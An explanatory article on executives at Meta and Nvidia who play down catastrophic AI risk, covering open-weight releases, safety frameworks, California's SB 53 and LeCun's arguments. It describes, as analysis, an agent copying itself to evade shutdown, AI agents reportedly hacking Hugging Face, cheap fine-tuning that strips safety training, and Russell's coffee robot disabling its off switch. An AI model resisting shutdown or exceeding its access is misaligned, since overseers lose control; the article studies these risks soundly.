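# Large technology firms whose leaders dismiss catastrophic AI risk

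## The firms, their models and the terms of the dispute

Several companies that build the most capable AI systems, or sell the hardware they run on, have leaders who say publicly that fears of an AI catastrophe are overblown. The clearest case is Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and the other large one is the chip designer Nvidia. The heads of some rival developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, sound much more worried in public but build similar systems. All the developers have to decide which models to release, to whom and after what tests, and an executive who thinks the danger is imaginary might decide differently from one who does not.

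### What could go wrong

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that AI causes large-scale and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass casualties. Existential risk is the part that involves human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People often treat the two as the same in argument, but someone can find extinction far-fetched and still worry about a pandemic that kills millions.

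California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws and policies as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This threshold is low compared with the scenarios that dominate public debate, so a firm's leader could dismiss those scenarios entirely and still run a company whose models pose catastrophic risks in the legal sense.

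Harm on this scale could come about in two ways, one of which is misuse by people. For example, a model could give a person with a grudge and a little knowledge of biology the troubleshooting help they would otherwise need from a trained colleague to grow and spread a dangerous virus. Specialists call this help uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with the tools that person already had. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons.

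The other route is loss of control, in which people permanently lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. Suppose a company gives full access to its cloud-computing accounts to an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself. The agent copies itself to rented machines elsewhere and keeps running after the company tries to switch it off.

According to Bengio and colleagues, this scenario requires three conditions: the system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and somebody must deploy it with the access to do damage.

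The second condition does not require malice in a machine, though newcomers often find it strange because it seems to. Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intended, and an ordinary flaw in training can cause this. In one experiment that the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That agent was not dangerous, but a far more capable system with a similar gap between its training and its developers' wishes might be.

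Experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Some consider it implausible, while others think it could result in human extinction. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. When a chief executive calls the risk overblown, it helps to ask which of these expectations the claim rests on. For example, evidence that models are still too weak to escape control is irrelevant to a claim that engineers will always be able to correct them.

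### Open and closed releases

A language model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

In a closed release, the developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore refuse requests, watch for abuse, close accounts, fix a fault for every user at once or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. Each user then decides what to do with their copy, and the developer cannot see how it is used.

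Users can also alter an open model, most often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. A hospital might do this to improve the model's medical notes, but the same technique can also remove safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a preprint on who should have access to which models, cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. It also cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed the protections from a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service. A developer can shut down such a service once it learns of the problem. Hosting sites can delist an open model, which will stop casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can go on using and sharing it.

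The case for open weights is serious. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so open release gives universities, small firms and speakers of neglected languages models they could not build themselves. Outside researchers can examine an open model directly, and users can run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that publishing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, while keeping others closed might concentrate a great deal of power.

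Much of the argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. If a dozen models of equal ability are already free to download, a thirteenth seems to change little. SB 53 contains a version of this reasoning, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The weakness of this reasoning, as Bengio and colleagues note, is that the total risk can climb even when each release looks harmless compared with the one before it.

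Bengio and colleagues put the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and the Singapore document puts it at only several months. An open release near the frontier therefore gives the public permanent access to nearly the best capability available.

Meta's critics object to the company calling its Llama models "open source", a looser label than "open weights". Meta has published the models' weights and code for running them, but it has withheld the training code and attached restrictive licence terms, so the models do not meet the usual standards of open-source software.

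### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when it finds them. It sets risk thresholds, which are levels of assessed risk that trigger set measures. OpenAI had such a document in 2023, and the practice spread across the industry after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies made the same promises to the British and South Korean governments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Meta among them, alongside Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI.

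*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) sets out the procedure the signatories promised to follow. A company first sets a threshold for the level of severe risk it would regard as intolerable, and gives examples. It assesses its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. If a model comes close to the threshold, the company applies safeguards and then estimates the remaining risk. It goes ahead only if that risk stays below the threshold. If no safeguard is good enough, the company promises to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each signatory was to publish its framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

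The type of release affects how much protection a filter that blocks questions about pathogens provides. On a closed model the filter stays in place unless somebody finds a way round it, but the user of an open model can leave it off. A developer that counts the filter when it works out the residual risk of an open release therefore underestimates that risk.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, represented the company at Seoul and saw no tension between the promises and open release. In his statement of support, he pointed to Llama 3, which Meta had just published with open weights.

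The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence, so a developer slightly behind its rivals could argue that its latest model is not covered. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international safety report, welcomed the promises at the time but said regulation would have to accompany them.

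Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that issued or updated a framework in 2025. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI insights from the AI Action Summit*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists Meta among the developers that have published thresholds.

In September 2025 California turned part of the practice into law. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer, one with revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, to write, publish and comply with a framework. The developer has 30 days to publish any material change, with a justification. The law also forbids a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its own models. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an executive who sincerely and reasonably believes the danger is small can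 presumably keep saying so.

### Meta and Nvidia

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chair and chief executive, and he controls the company through a majority of its shareholder votes. Each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten. Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, reports that he held 99.8% of the Class B shares and 60.8% of all votes at 1 April 2026. The share counts in the same document imply that he owns roughly 14% of the company.

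At Meta's annual meeting on 27 May 2026, shareholders voted on a proposal about the two-class structure. The board opposed the proposal, and it received 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results*, a tally in a newsletter on corporate governance. The attendance figures that Meta (2026) filed afterwards come to about 5.2 billion votes, of which Zuckerberg's holding accounts for 3.4 billion. If he voted all his shares against the proposal, it failed even though more than three quarters of the remaining votes were in favour.

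The board defends the structure on the grounds that it lets the board and management focus on the long term, and that directors provide independent oversight. Meta classifies eleven of the twelve directors elected in 2026 as independent. They may well argue with Zuckerberg in private, but he can decide each of their elections alone.

Meta has two main AI laboratories. FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) dates from 2013. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, built it up and stayed on as Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. In mid-2025 Zuckerberg created the second, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and put Alexandr Wang, until then head of the data company Scale AI, in charge. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly surpasses the best humans in nearly every field.

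Meta's models come in two families. Llama, which began in 2023, made the company the best-known American publisher of open weights. Its successor, Muse, began in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which was closed at launch. Axios covered the release in "Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang" (April 2026).

Meta's capital spending, which goes largely on data centres and the equipment inside them, was $72.2 billion in 2025 and could reach $145 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's "Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year, more than every military budget except..." (September 2026). The 2025 figure was more than a third of that year's revenue of $201 billion.

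Nvidia receives a good share of what AI developers spend on equipment. It designs the processors that most of them use to train and run their models, and it publishes its own open-weight models under the name Nemotron. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* places Nvidia and Meta among the firms that favour open weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI among those that favour closed models. The division is rough, since OpenAI published two open-weight models in 2025 and Meta has moved some way towards closed ones. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open weights, because everyone who downloads an open model needs hardware to run it.

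Few people outside Meta can deny Zuckerberg the money for his plans. A start-up founder can hold equally strong opinions, and sometimes has as much control of the votes, but a start-up usually depends on repeated rounds of funding, and investors who think its founder reckless can decline to pay for the next model. Meta made an operating profit of $83 billion in 2025, more than its entire capital spending that year. The top of its 2026 capital spending plan is well above that profit, however, and Meta may need lenders or faster growth to reach it.

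An average of 3.58 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day in December 2025, so a model that Zuckerberg approves can reach a large part of humanity without anybody seeking it out. He has said he wants this, describing the company in its first-quarter results (Meta, 2026) as on track to bring "personal superintelligence" to billions of people.

Nvidia has one class of voting shares, and Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, owns only a few per cent of the company, so shareholders could in principle remove him. His views carry weight because nearly every AI developer, whether or not its own leaders are worried about catastrophic risk, depends on Nvidia's products.

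## What counts as dismissing catastrophic risk

Selective quotation can make either Zuckerberg or Huang look reckless or careful about AI risk, so the word "dismiss" needs a fixed meaning. Reporters often group the two men together. Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* summarized Zuckerberg's long August 2026 essay on AI as an argument that the most common concerns are overblown, and *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) describes Huang as the main opponent of "AI doomerism". But Zuckerberg's essay has a section on how people might lose control of AI, and Huang has called AI safety "paramount".

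Dismissal here means publicly denying that catastrophic risk is large enough, or near enough, to justify constraints on AI development. For example, an executive might say that a disaster will almost certainly never happen, or that it is so many decades away that nobody needs to act yet. The denial has to be public because outsiders cannot check what an executive privately believes.

A constraint is a limit on what a developer may train or release that the developer cannot drop at will. Examples are a law, a regulator's power to block a release, or an agreement with rivals that outsiders can check. Holding back a model for three months because engineers are uneasy may be wise, but it is not a constraint, because the company can change its mind at any time. Safety frameworks are in between, since companies write their own but California now requires large developers to follow theirs.

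A problem with this definition is that it can classify two leaders differently even when they agree about the odds. Suppose two chief executives both think there is a 1% chance that AI causes thousands of deaths in the next decade. One supports compulsory testing, and the other opposes it because the risk seems too small to justify it. Only the second dismisses the risk under this definition. A cut-off at a fixed probability would avoid the problem, but these leaders almost never give a probability. Huang did give one, of zero, but only for a single date.

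### Optimism, principle and negligence

People with high hopes for AI can hold any view of its dangers. Many who expect it to help cure diseases also expect it to make biological weapons easier to build. In June 2025, Zuckerberg told his staff in a memo that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he would do what it took for Meta to lead, according to Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity*. The memo shows his ambition but is poor evidence of how dangerous he thought the technology might be.

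Some people reject constraints on principle without denying the risk. Someone might think a catastrophe quite likely and still believe that a government should no more license AI models than printing presses. A useful test is whether the speaker would accept constraints if they thought the danger was greater.

Zuckerberg said on a 2024 podcast that openly releasing models might no longer be safe if AI capabilities changed significantly (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). His support for publishing model weights therefore depends partly on how dangerous he thinks the models are.

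Negligence depends on what a company does, whatever its leader says. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* reports that AI agents from OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined calls to slow development in September. How careful OpenAI had been is debatable, but Altman was not denying the danger. Conversely, a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary might still run thorough tests because customers or the law require them.

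### Five claims

Executives who play down catastrophic risk make at least five different claims, often several in one interview. Evidence against one claim may be irrelevant to the others.

The most direct way to dismiss catastrophic risk is to claim that its probability is negligible, but the meaning of that claim depends on which outcome the speaker has in mind. Someone who rules out extinction may not have addressed misuse, which a model far short of superintelligence could make easier.

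A more technical claim is that present methods cannot produce dangerous AI. People who hold this view can accept that some future machine would be hard to control and deny only that today's language models are leading to it. They are denying that the danger is near, so their argument may no longer apply when somebody invents a better method. The claim is also more relevant to loss of control than to misuse.

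Other executives say that a different risk is greater than catastrophic AI risk. This alone is not dismissal, because both risks can be large enough to warrant precautions. It becomes dismissal when the executive uses the comparison to argue against taking any precautions against catastrophic AI risk, or says that those precautions would do more harm than the risk itself.

An executive may also say that the risk is real but needs no new rules or coordination. Whether this counts as dismissal depends on the reason. An executive who thinks existing law and companies' own caution already make a catastrophe unlikely is mildly dismissing the risk, because they consider what remains too small to justify constraints. Someone who thinks the danger is enormous but that no government could enforce a limit on it is not dismissing the risk.

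The last claim is that people who warn about catastrophic risk have ulterior motives. This could be true at any level of risk. A locksmith who warns the neighbourhood about burglars has an interest in selling locks, whether or not there are burglars. An accusation about motives can be a good reason to check a warning more carefully, but it cannot show that the warning is false.

### Zuckerberg from 2017 to 2026

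On 23 July 2017, Zuckerberg took questions live on Facebook. One viewer had recently watched an interview in which Elon Musk called AI his largest fear for the future, and asked for Zuckerberg's view (World Economic Forum, 2017). Zuckerberg replied that he was optimistic, that he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that he found them "pretty irresponsible". Axios (2017) also quotes his prediction that AI would greatly improve people's lives within five to ten years.

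Musk replied on Twitter two days later that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". The same day, Zuckerberg mentioned that a Facebook AI paper had won an award at a computer vision conference, and Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg argues against Elon Musk's view of artificial intelligence again* (2017) presented this as a retort. By then the two men were arguing about credentials, and neither had given a probability of catastrophe.

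In his 2017 remarks, Zuckerberg implied that the probability of catastrophe is negligible but did not quite say so. He called the warnings irresponsible, which criticizes their effects but does not accuse anyone of hidden motives, and he did not mention regulation in the published quotations. The remarks are dismissive in tone, and most people would call them dismissal, but they meet the strict definition only in part.

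Eight years later he sounded quite different. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, he wrote that the company had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable". He thought superintelligence was in sight and said it would "raise novel safety concerns". He wrote that Meta would have to be rigorous about these concerns and "careful about what we choose to open source".

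The letter does not count as dismissal, because Zuckerberg granted that the risks were new and said Meta would be careful about which models it released openly. However, he did not say which concerns he meant or what finding would lead Meta to withhold a model, which left the decision entirely to Meta. The caution also had a commercial use. Nolan points out that rivals can copy and adapt an open model, which is one reason most leading developers keep theirs closed. In 2024 Zuckerberg had said that open releases did not undercut Meta's revenue as they would for companies that sell access to models. It is unclear from the letter how much of the change came from worry about safety.

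By the summer of 2026, Zuckerberg was complaining about other people's fears again. He told the New York Times that the talk from rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that the debate needed voices of realism, according to TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI*. His fullest statement is an essay Meta published on 10 August 2026. *The Future is for Everyone* argues that the great danger is a few people or institutions controlling superintelligence. Before its release, he told Axios that he was more worried about centralization than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

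Zuckerberg claims that concentrated power is a greater risk, but this worry overlaps with the usual fears about AI. He lists "AI itself" among the possible holders of such power, alongside individuals, businesses and governments. He also describes how control could be lost. An AI system that improves its own efficiency might get a hundred times more intelligence from the same electricity. It could then outmatch everyone else combined and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". Many of the people he criticises for their gloom would accept that description. Even a human regime that used superintelligence to hold power for ever could be an existential risk, because humanity would permanently lose its prospects.

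In the August essay, Zuckerberg does not deny that AI could go catastrophically wrong. Whether he dismisses the risk depends on his position on constraints, which is hard to determine. He says that government policy is necessary to mitigate the risks, and he wants labs to give the government early versions of their models during training. But the government would use them to find and repair weak points in critical systems, and he stresses that this should not delay or restrict the public's access. Officials would learn about a dangerous model early but would not gain any power to stop it.

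Zuckerberg also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This goes further than a promise to be careful, but it is unclear how binding it is, because Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the directors. He partly acknowledges this problem when he calls Meta "founder-controlled" and says that nobody should be the sole decision-maker.

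He is much firmer about anything that would slow American companies. He writes that even a month's delay to model releases could add "significant risk" to American leadership, and that falling behind in AI would almost certainly be a larger national security problem than any specific issue in its development. If he means "any" literally, that includes an engineered pandemic. This is the closest the essay comes to dismissal, because he ranks every specific danger of building AI below the danger of building it too slowly and argues against delay on that basis. However, he allows that taking more time to deal with new risks might be safer where American labs lead by more than a few months.

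His treatment of biological and chemical weapons is similarly mixed. He asks for "additional humility" because there are few historical precedents for estimating the risk, and he wants labs to keep reducing it. He would adjust the strategy further if harmful examples began to appear. That would be reasonable for most products, but the first clear example involving a contagious pathogen could itself be the catastrophe.

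In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a plan that included a slowdown coordinated between companies and countries. Altman and Musk soon expressed support. On 15 September Zuckerberg replied on X that each company was responsible for going no faster than safety allowed, had good reason to do so and could manage it alone (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months, and "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

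Zuckerberg did support some outside involvement. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quotes him calling independent evaluators "industry best practice" and asking for more of them and a wider variety. He also said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people rather than "racing towards recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that do the research to build more capable ones, and that other labs could do the same.

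One form of dismissal is the claim that the risk is real but needs no new coordination. Zuckerberg did not rule out a catastrophe, but he said that commercial incentives and legal liability were enough to make each lab careful, which implies that the remaining risk is too small to justify a joint slowdown. This meets the definition of dismissal, but it is much weaker than his 2017 comments because he accepts that a lab may need to slow down and denies only that anyone else should make it do so. His position had not changed by late September. The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports him saying that companies could pause development themselves over safety concerns and that demand would push them to make their products safe.

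### Yann LeCun

LeCun was for years the most outspoken sceptic at Meta. In June 2023 he told journalists from the BBC and other outlets that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". That October he told the Financial Times that a debate about existential risk was premature until somebody could design a system that learned as well as a cat. He opposed regulation of AI research and development, and accused the large companies calling for rules of wanting to shut out competitors under the guise of safety. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that it was "complete B.S." to think AI would soon be powerful enough to endanger humanity.

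These statements fit the definition better than anything Zuckerberg has said. LeCun denied that the danger was near, opposed constraints for that reason and questioned the motives of people who disagreed. He argued mainly that present methods could not produce dangerous systems, because language models lack abilities that even animals have. He could therefore regard a future system as dangerous without contradicting himself, though he also thought engineers would be able to make such systems safe.

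In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would work on a different approach to AI. He does not seem to have left over a disagreement about catastrophic risk. Because he has left, his statements from 2023 and 2024 are evidence of the views of Meta's leadership in those years, but not in 2026. If he is right that today's methods are a dead end, the danger is further off, but that is only partly reassuring because he is now trying to build methods that avoid their limits.

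### Jensen Huang

Huang made his best-known statement in a CBS News interview on 18 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic, had claimed that AI developers sincerely believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Huang replied that there was a "0% chance" that the world would end in 2030. He called such predictions irresponsible and "not grounded in science".

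Taken literally, Huang's claim is about one date, so a person could agree with it and still think that AI will probably destroy civilisation in 2040. It is also only about the end of the world, so it leaves open a disaster in 2029 that kills a million people. Zero is too strong an estimate even for the period it covers, because someone who really assigned no probability to an event could never revise that figure, whatever the evidence. Huang presumably meant that the idea was not worth taking seriously. That position is more defensible, but it needs an argument about how fast AI is improving, which an estimate of zero does not provide.

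His other statements are broader. In July 2026, Hong reports, he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", without limiting the claim to any period, and that policymakers should not let "science fiction" drive policy. At a G20 event in early September he said that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave "hypothetical, theoretical harm" alone. That standard rules out most measures against catastrophic risk, since a catastrophe that has not happened is hypothetical. He also said in the CBS News interview that existing laws on product liability and unauthorised entry to computers were sufficient, and that he agreed with President Trump that the industry needed no more guardrails.

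Taken together, these remarks count as dismissal. Huang says extinction is not a serious possibility and uses this to argue against new rules, although he has said much less about smaller disasters.

He also accuses the people giving the warnings of bad faith. Hong quotes him as saying that the warnings made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he did not know what those reasons were. This inference works only if the warnings really are senseless, which is the point in dispute. Someone who finds them plausible does not need a hidden motive to explain why Altman or Amodei would repeat them.

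Huang has an obvious interest of his own, since a slowdown could hurt Nvidia's sales. Demand for its chips has made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world, at about $5.3 trillion. When CBS News asked why Americans should trust him, he answered that Nvidia's success depended on safe products. Hong complicates this account by adding that Nvidia would also sell chips for defending against rogue AI agents. Nvidia's and Anthropic's commercial interests don't make Huang's or Amodei's claims false.

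Huang thinks that AI can do harm. He told CBS News that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Ten days after the interview, Nvidia released a safety platform for AI agents. One part confines an agent to an isolated environment with limited access to files, networks and passwords, and another monitors it from separate hardware and can shut it down. Nvidia said the platform could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Huang therefore accepts that agents can break out of their limits and treats this as a fault that better products will fix.

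### Alexandr Wang and Meta's current position

On 22 November 2026, Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a post on X titled "Superintelligence is arriving". A mathematician at Anthropic had just announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. The mathematician had found the proof with the help of the company's model Claude. Wang grew up in Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the first atomic bomb. He wrote that many physicists would consider the bomb "a homework problem" by comparison (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

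Wang argued that AI research demands much less intellect than the Riemann Hypothesis, so models will be intelligent enough to automate all of it and will be "clearly superhuman at improving themselves" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). He expected them to speed up other fields too, including weapons research. He found it hard to imagine that people could keep control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. He thought decisions over the next year would have great consequences.

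One weakness in this argument is that a person worked on the proof with the model, although the Free Press Journal cites a report that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. Another is that a system able to help with a very hard proof may not be able to run a research programme, where experiments take time and nobody can check the answer line by line. Wang concedes part of this when he says that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". Those gaps could close quickly or take years.

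Wang's argument is the opposite of dismissal. He says that the danger is large and close, and that avoiding it probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path". He calls it "lazy thinking" to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safely. But he does not ask for a law, a pause or any other specific constraint. The Free Press Journal notes that he does not say whether Meta's own approach is part of the default path.

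He came closer to an answer the next day in a second post, which TheWrap read as a clarification of his position. He said that leaders of other labs had already made many of the same points, and that his own was that the path was not inevitable. He also said he was proud of what he and Zuckerberg had done to make safety a top focus, including the months-long delay to Muse and Meta's part in the "SI Accords". NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* describes the September 2026 agreement as a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews. Wang also credited Zuckerberg with asking all labs to devote the "vast majority" of their computing power to people and customers.

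Zuckerberg's phrase had been "the significant majority", which is a looser promise. Even on Wang's version, Meta could spend a great deal on self-improving AI, since a tenth of the $145 billion it may invest in 2026 would be $14.5 billion. Although Zuckerberg wants to limit the share that goes to recursive self-improvement, he argued in the August essay that a lab must give it a substantial amount of computing power or fall behind.

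Zuckerberg and Wang agree more than the headlines suggested. Both think superintelligence is near, both say self-improving AI could lead to a loss of control, and both want technology that gives individuals more power. They differ over how reassuring the outlook is. Zuckerberg believes that if billions of people have agents that serve their own goals, those agents will keep each other in check. In his post, Wang describes no comparable mechanism and says only that he believes a good outcome is possible if the industry changes course.

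Meta's leadership is therefore divided on catastrophic risk as of late November 2026. Wang does not dismiss it. Zuckerberg no longer treats it as a fantasy, as he seemed to in 2017, but his statements of August and September still fit the milder form of the definition, because he thinks the risk is too small, or too well handled by each company, to justify an outside limit on the pace of development. His view counts for more than Wang's because he controls the company. He would no longer fit the definition if he supported a limit on recursive self-improvement that Meta could not lift by itself. Such a limit seems to follow from Wang's argument, though Wang has not proposed one.

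### Statements by date

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | 23 July 2017 | People who "drum up" doomsday scenarios are "pretty irresponsible" | Negligible probability, by implication |
| LeCun | June 2023 | Fears of AI threatening humanity are "preposterously ridiculous" | Negligible probability |
| LeCun | October 2023 | The debate is premature until AI can learn as well as a cat; large firms want rules that shut out competitors | Present methods cannot get there; ulterior motives |
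| LeCun | October 2024 | The idea that AI will soon endanger humanity is "complete B.S." | Present methods cannot get there |
| Zuckerberg | 30 July 2025 | Superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns", and Meta must be careful about what it releases openly | Not dismissal |
| Huang | July 2026 | The idea that AI will end humanity is "complete nonsense" | Negligible probability |
| Zuckerberg | 10 August 2026 | Concentrated control is the main danger, and even a month's delay to American releases could be harmful | Another risk is greater |
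| Huang | Early September 2026 | Governments should regulate actual harm, not hypothetical harm | No new rules needed |
| Zuckerberg | 15 September 2026 | Each lab has the incentive and the ability to slow itself down | No new rules or coordination needed |
| Huang | 18 September 2026 | There is a "0% chance" that the world ends in 2030; existing law is enough; those who warn have "ulterior reasons" | Negligible probability, for one date; no new rules needed; ulterior motives |
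| Wang | 22 November 2026 | It is hard to imagine people controlling unconstrained recursive self-improvement | Not dismissal |
| Wang | 23 November 2026 | The path is "not inevitable", and Meta has made safety a top focus | Not dismissal |

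## The argument that the danger is remote or solvable by ordinary engineering

Huang says that forecasts of an AI catastrophe make no sense, but he has rarely explained why. LeCun has probably given the fullest explanation of anyone who has held a senior post at Meta or Nvidia. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, notes that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

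LeCun has made his case in a 2019 article, a 2022 paper and a run of talks and interviews in 2026. It has four premises:

1. Language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, so dangerous AI is not close.
2. Intelligence does not bring with it any drive to dominate.
3. Designers choose an AI system's objectives and can build guardrails into them.
4. Engineers will make mistakes and fix them step by step, as they did with aircraft.

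LeCun's claim about language models is a reason to think the danger is remote. His other claims are reasons to think engineers can handle it whenever it arrives, so he could be wrong about language models and still be right that people will stay in control.

This argument addresses only loss of control. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that machines will not start a war by themselves. They also wrote that AI "almost certainly will" be weaponized, and that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war under human command. Such a war would be a catastrophe by any definition, even with humans in control.

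### The limits of language models

LeCun thinks language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, will never properly grasp the physical world, because data from cameras and other sensors is messier than text and harder to predict. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative, with Nvidia among the investors.

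It is not quite clear how strong his claim is. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he explained why he considers language models a dead end. A month earlier, according to Observer, he had said that building better ones could be one path forward but was "kind of a slow way". If it is only slow, companies' spending on language models might still get them there.

In 2019 LeCun argued about these questions on Facebook with Bengio, Zador and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in a thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could find new strategies for reaching an objective in the real world. Until somebody had the beginnings of one, he thought, the debate was like arguing about the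 sex of angels. Some of what he said about the state of the field is now out of date.

LeCun was right about the systems of 2019. By July 2026, however, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were dividing up work and changing strategy over several days as they broke into another company's servers, and they did this without needing his new kind of machine.

LeCun has allowed for some of this progress. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). This exception is important because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. Language models that become good enough at both to speed up the search for better methods could help produce dangerous AI, even if they never become dangerous themselves.

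None of this contradicts his view that language models understand the physical world poorly. He also predicted in June that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center" (Amodei's phrase) in 2027, which nobody can confirm until that year is over.

A system can also be dangerous well below human level. An agent that could not load a dishwasher may still be able to break into a computer network or help a novice make a biological weapon. LeCun replied in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. This fine-tuning works better for closed models than for open ones, whose users can cheaply undo it.

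### Whether intelligence brings a drive to survive

LeCun and Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the desire for power because the two went together in our evolution. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and among primates intelligence helped individuals rise in the group. AI systems have no such history. Scientific American gives the example of female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. In this view, intelligence is a means to whatever goals the designers set.

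Many people who worry about AI agree with all of that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. His worry comes from instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro had set out in 2008. Some intermediate steps are useful for nearly every goal. A system can do more towards its goal if it stays switched on, or if it has more money, information or computing power. A capable system may therefore seek these things without any instinct for them. It may also resist having its goal changed, because pursuing a different goal would make it less likely to achieve its present one.

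In the Facebook thread, Russell reduced this to a robot that fetches coffee. The robot gets a reward only for delivering the coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for the delivery, and the human will intervene with probability p. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. So it presses the button whenever p is above zero, even though nobody built hatred or a fear of death into it.

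LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would build such a robot. In the example's terms, the designer should attach a penalty, c, to pressing the button. Pressing then has an expected value of 1 − c, so the robot leaves the human alone as long as c is larger than p. LeCun compared leaving out this safeguard to building a car without brakes.

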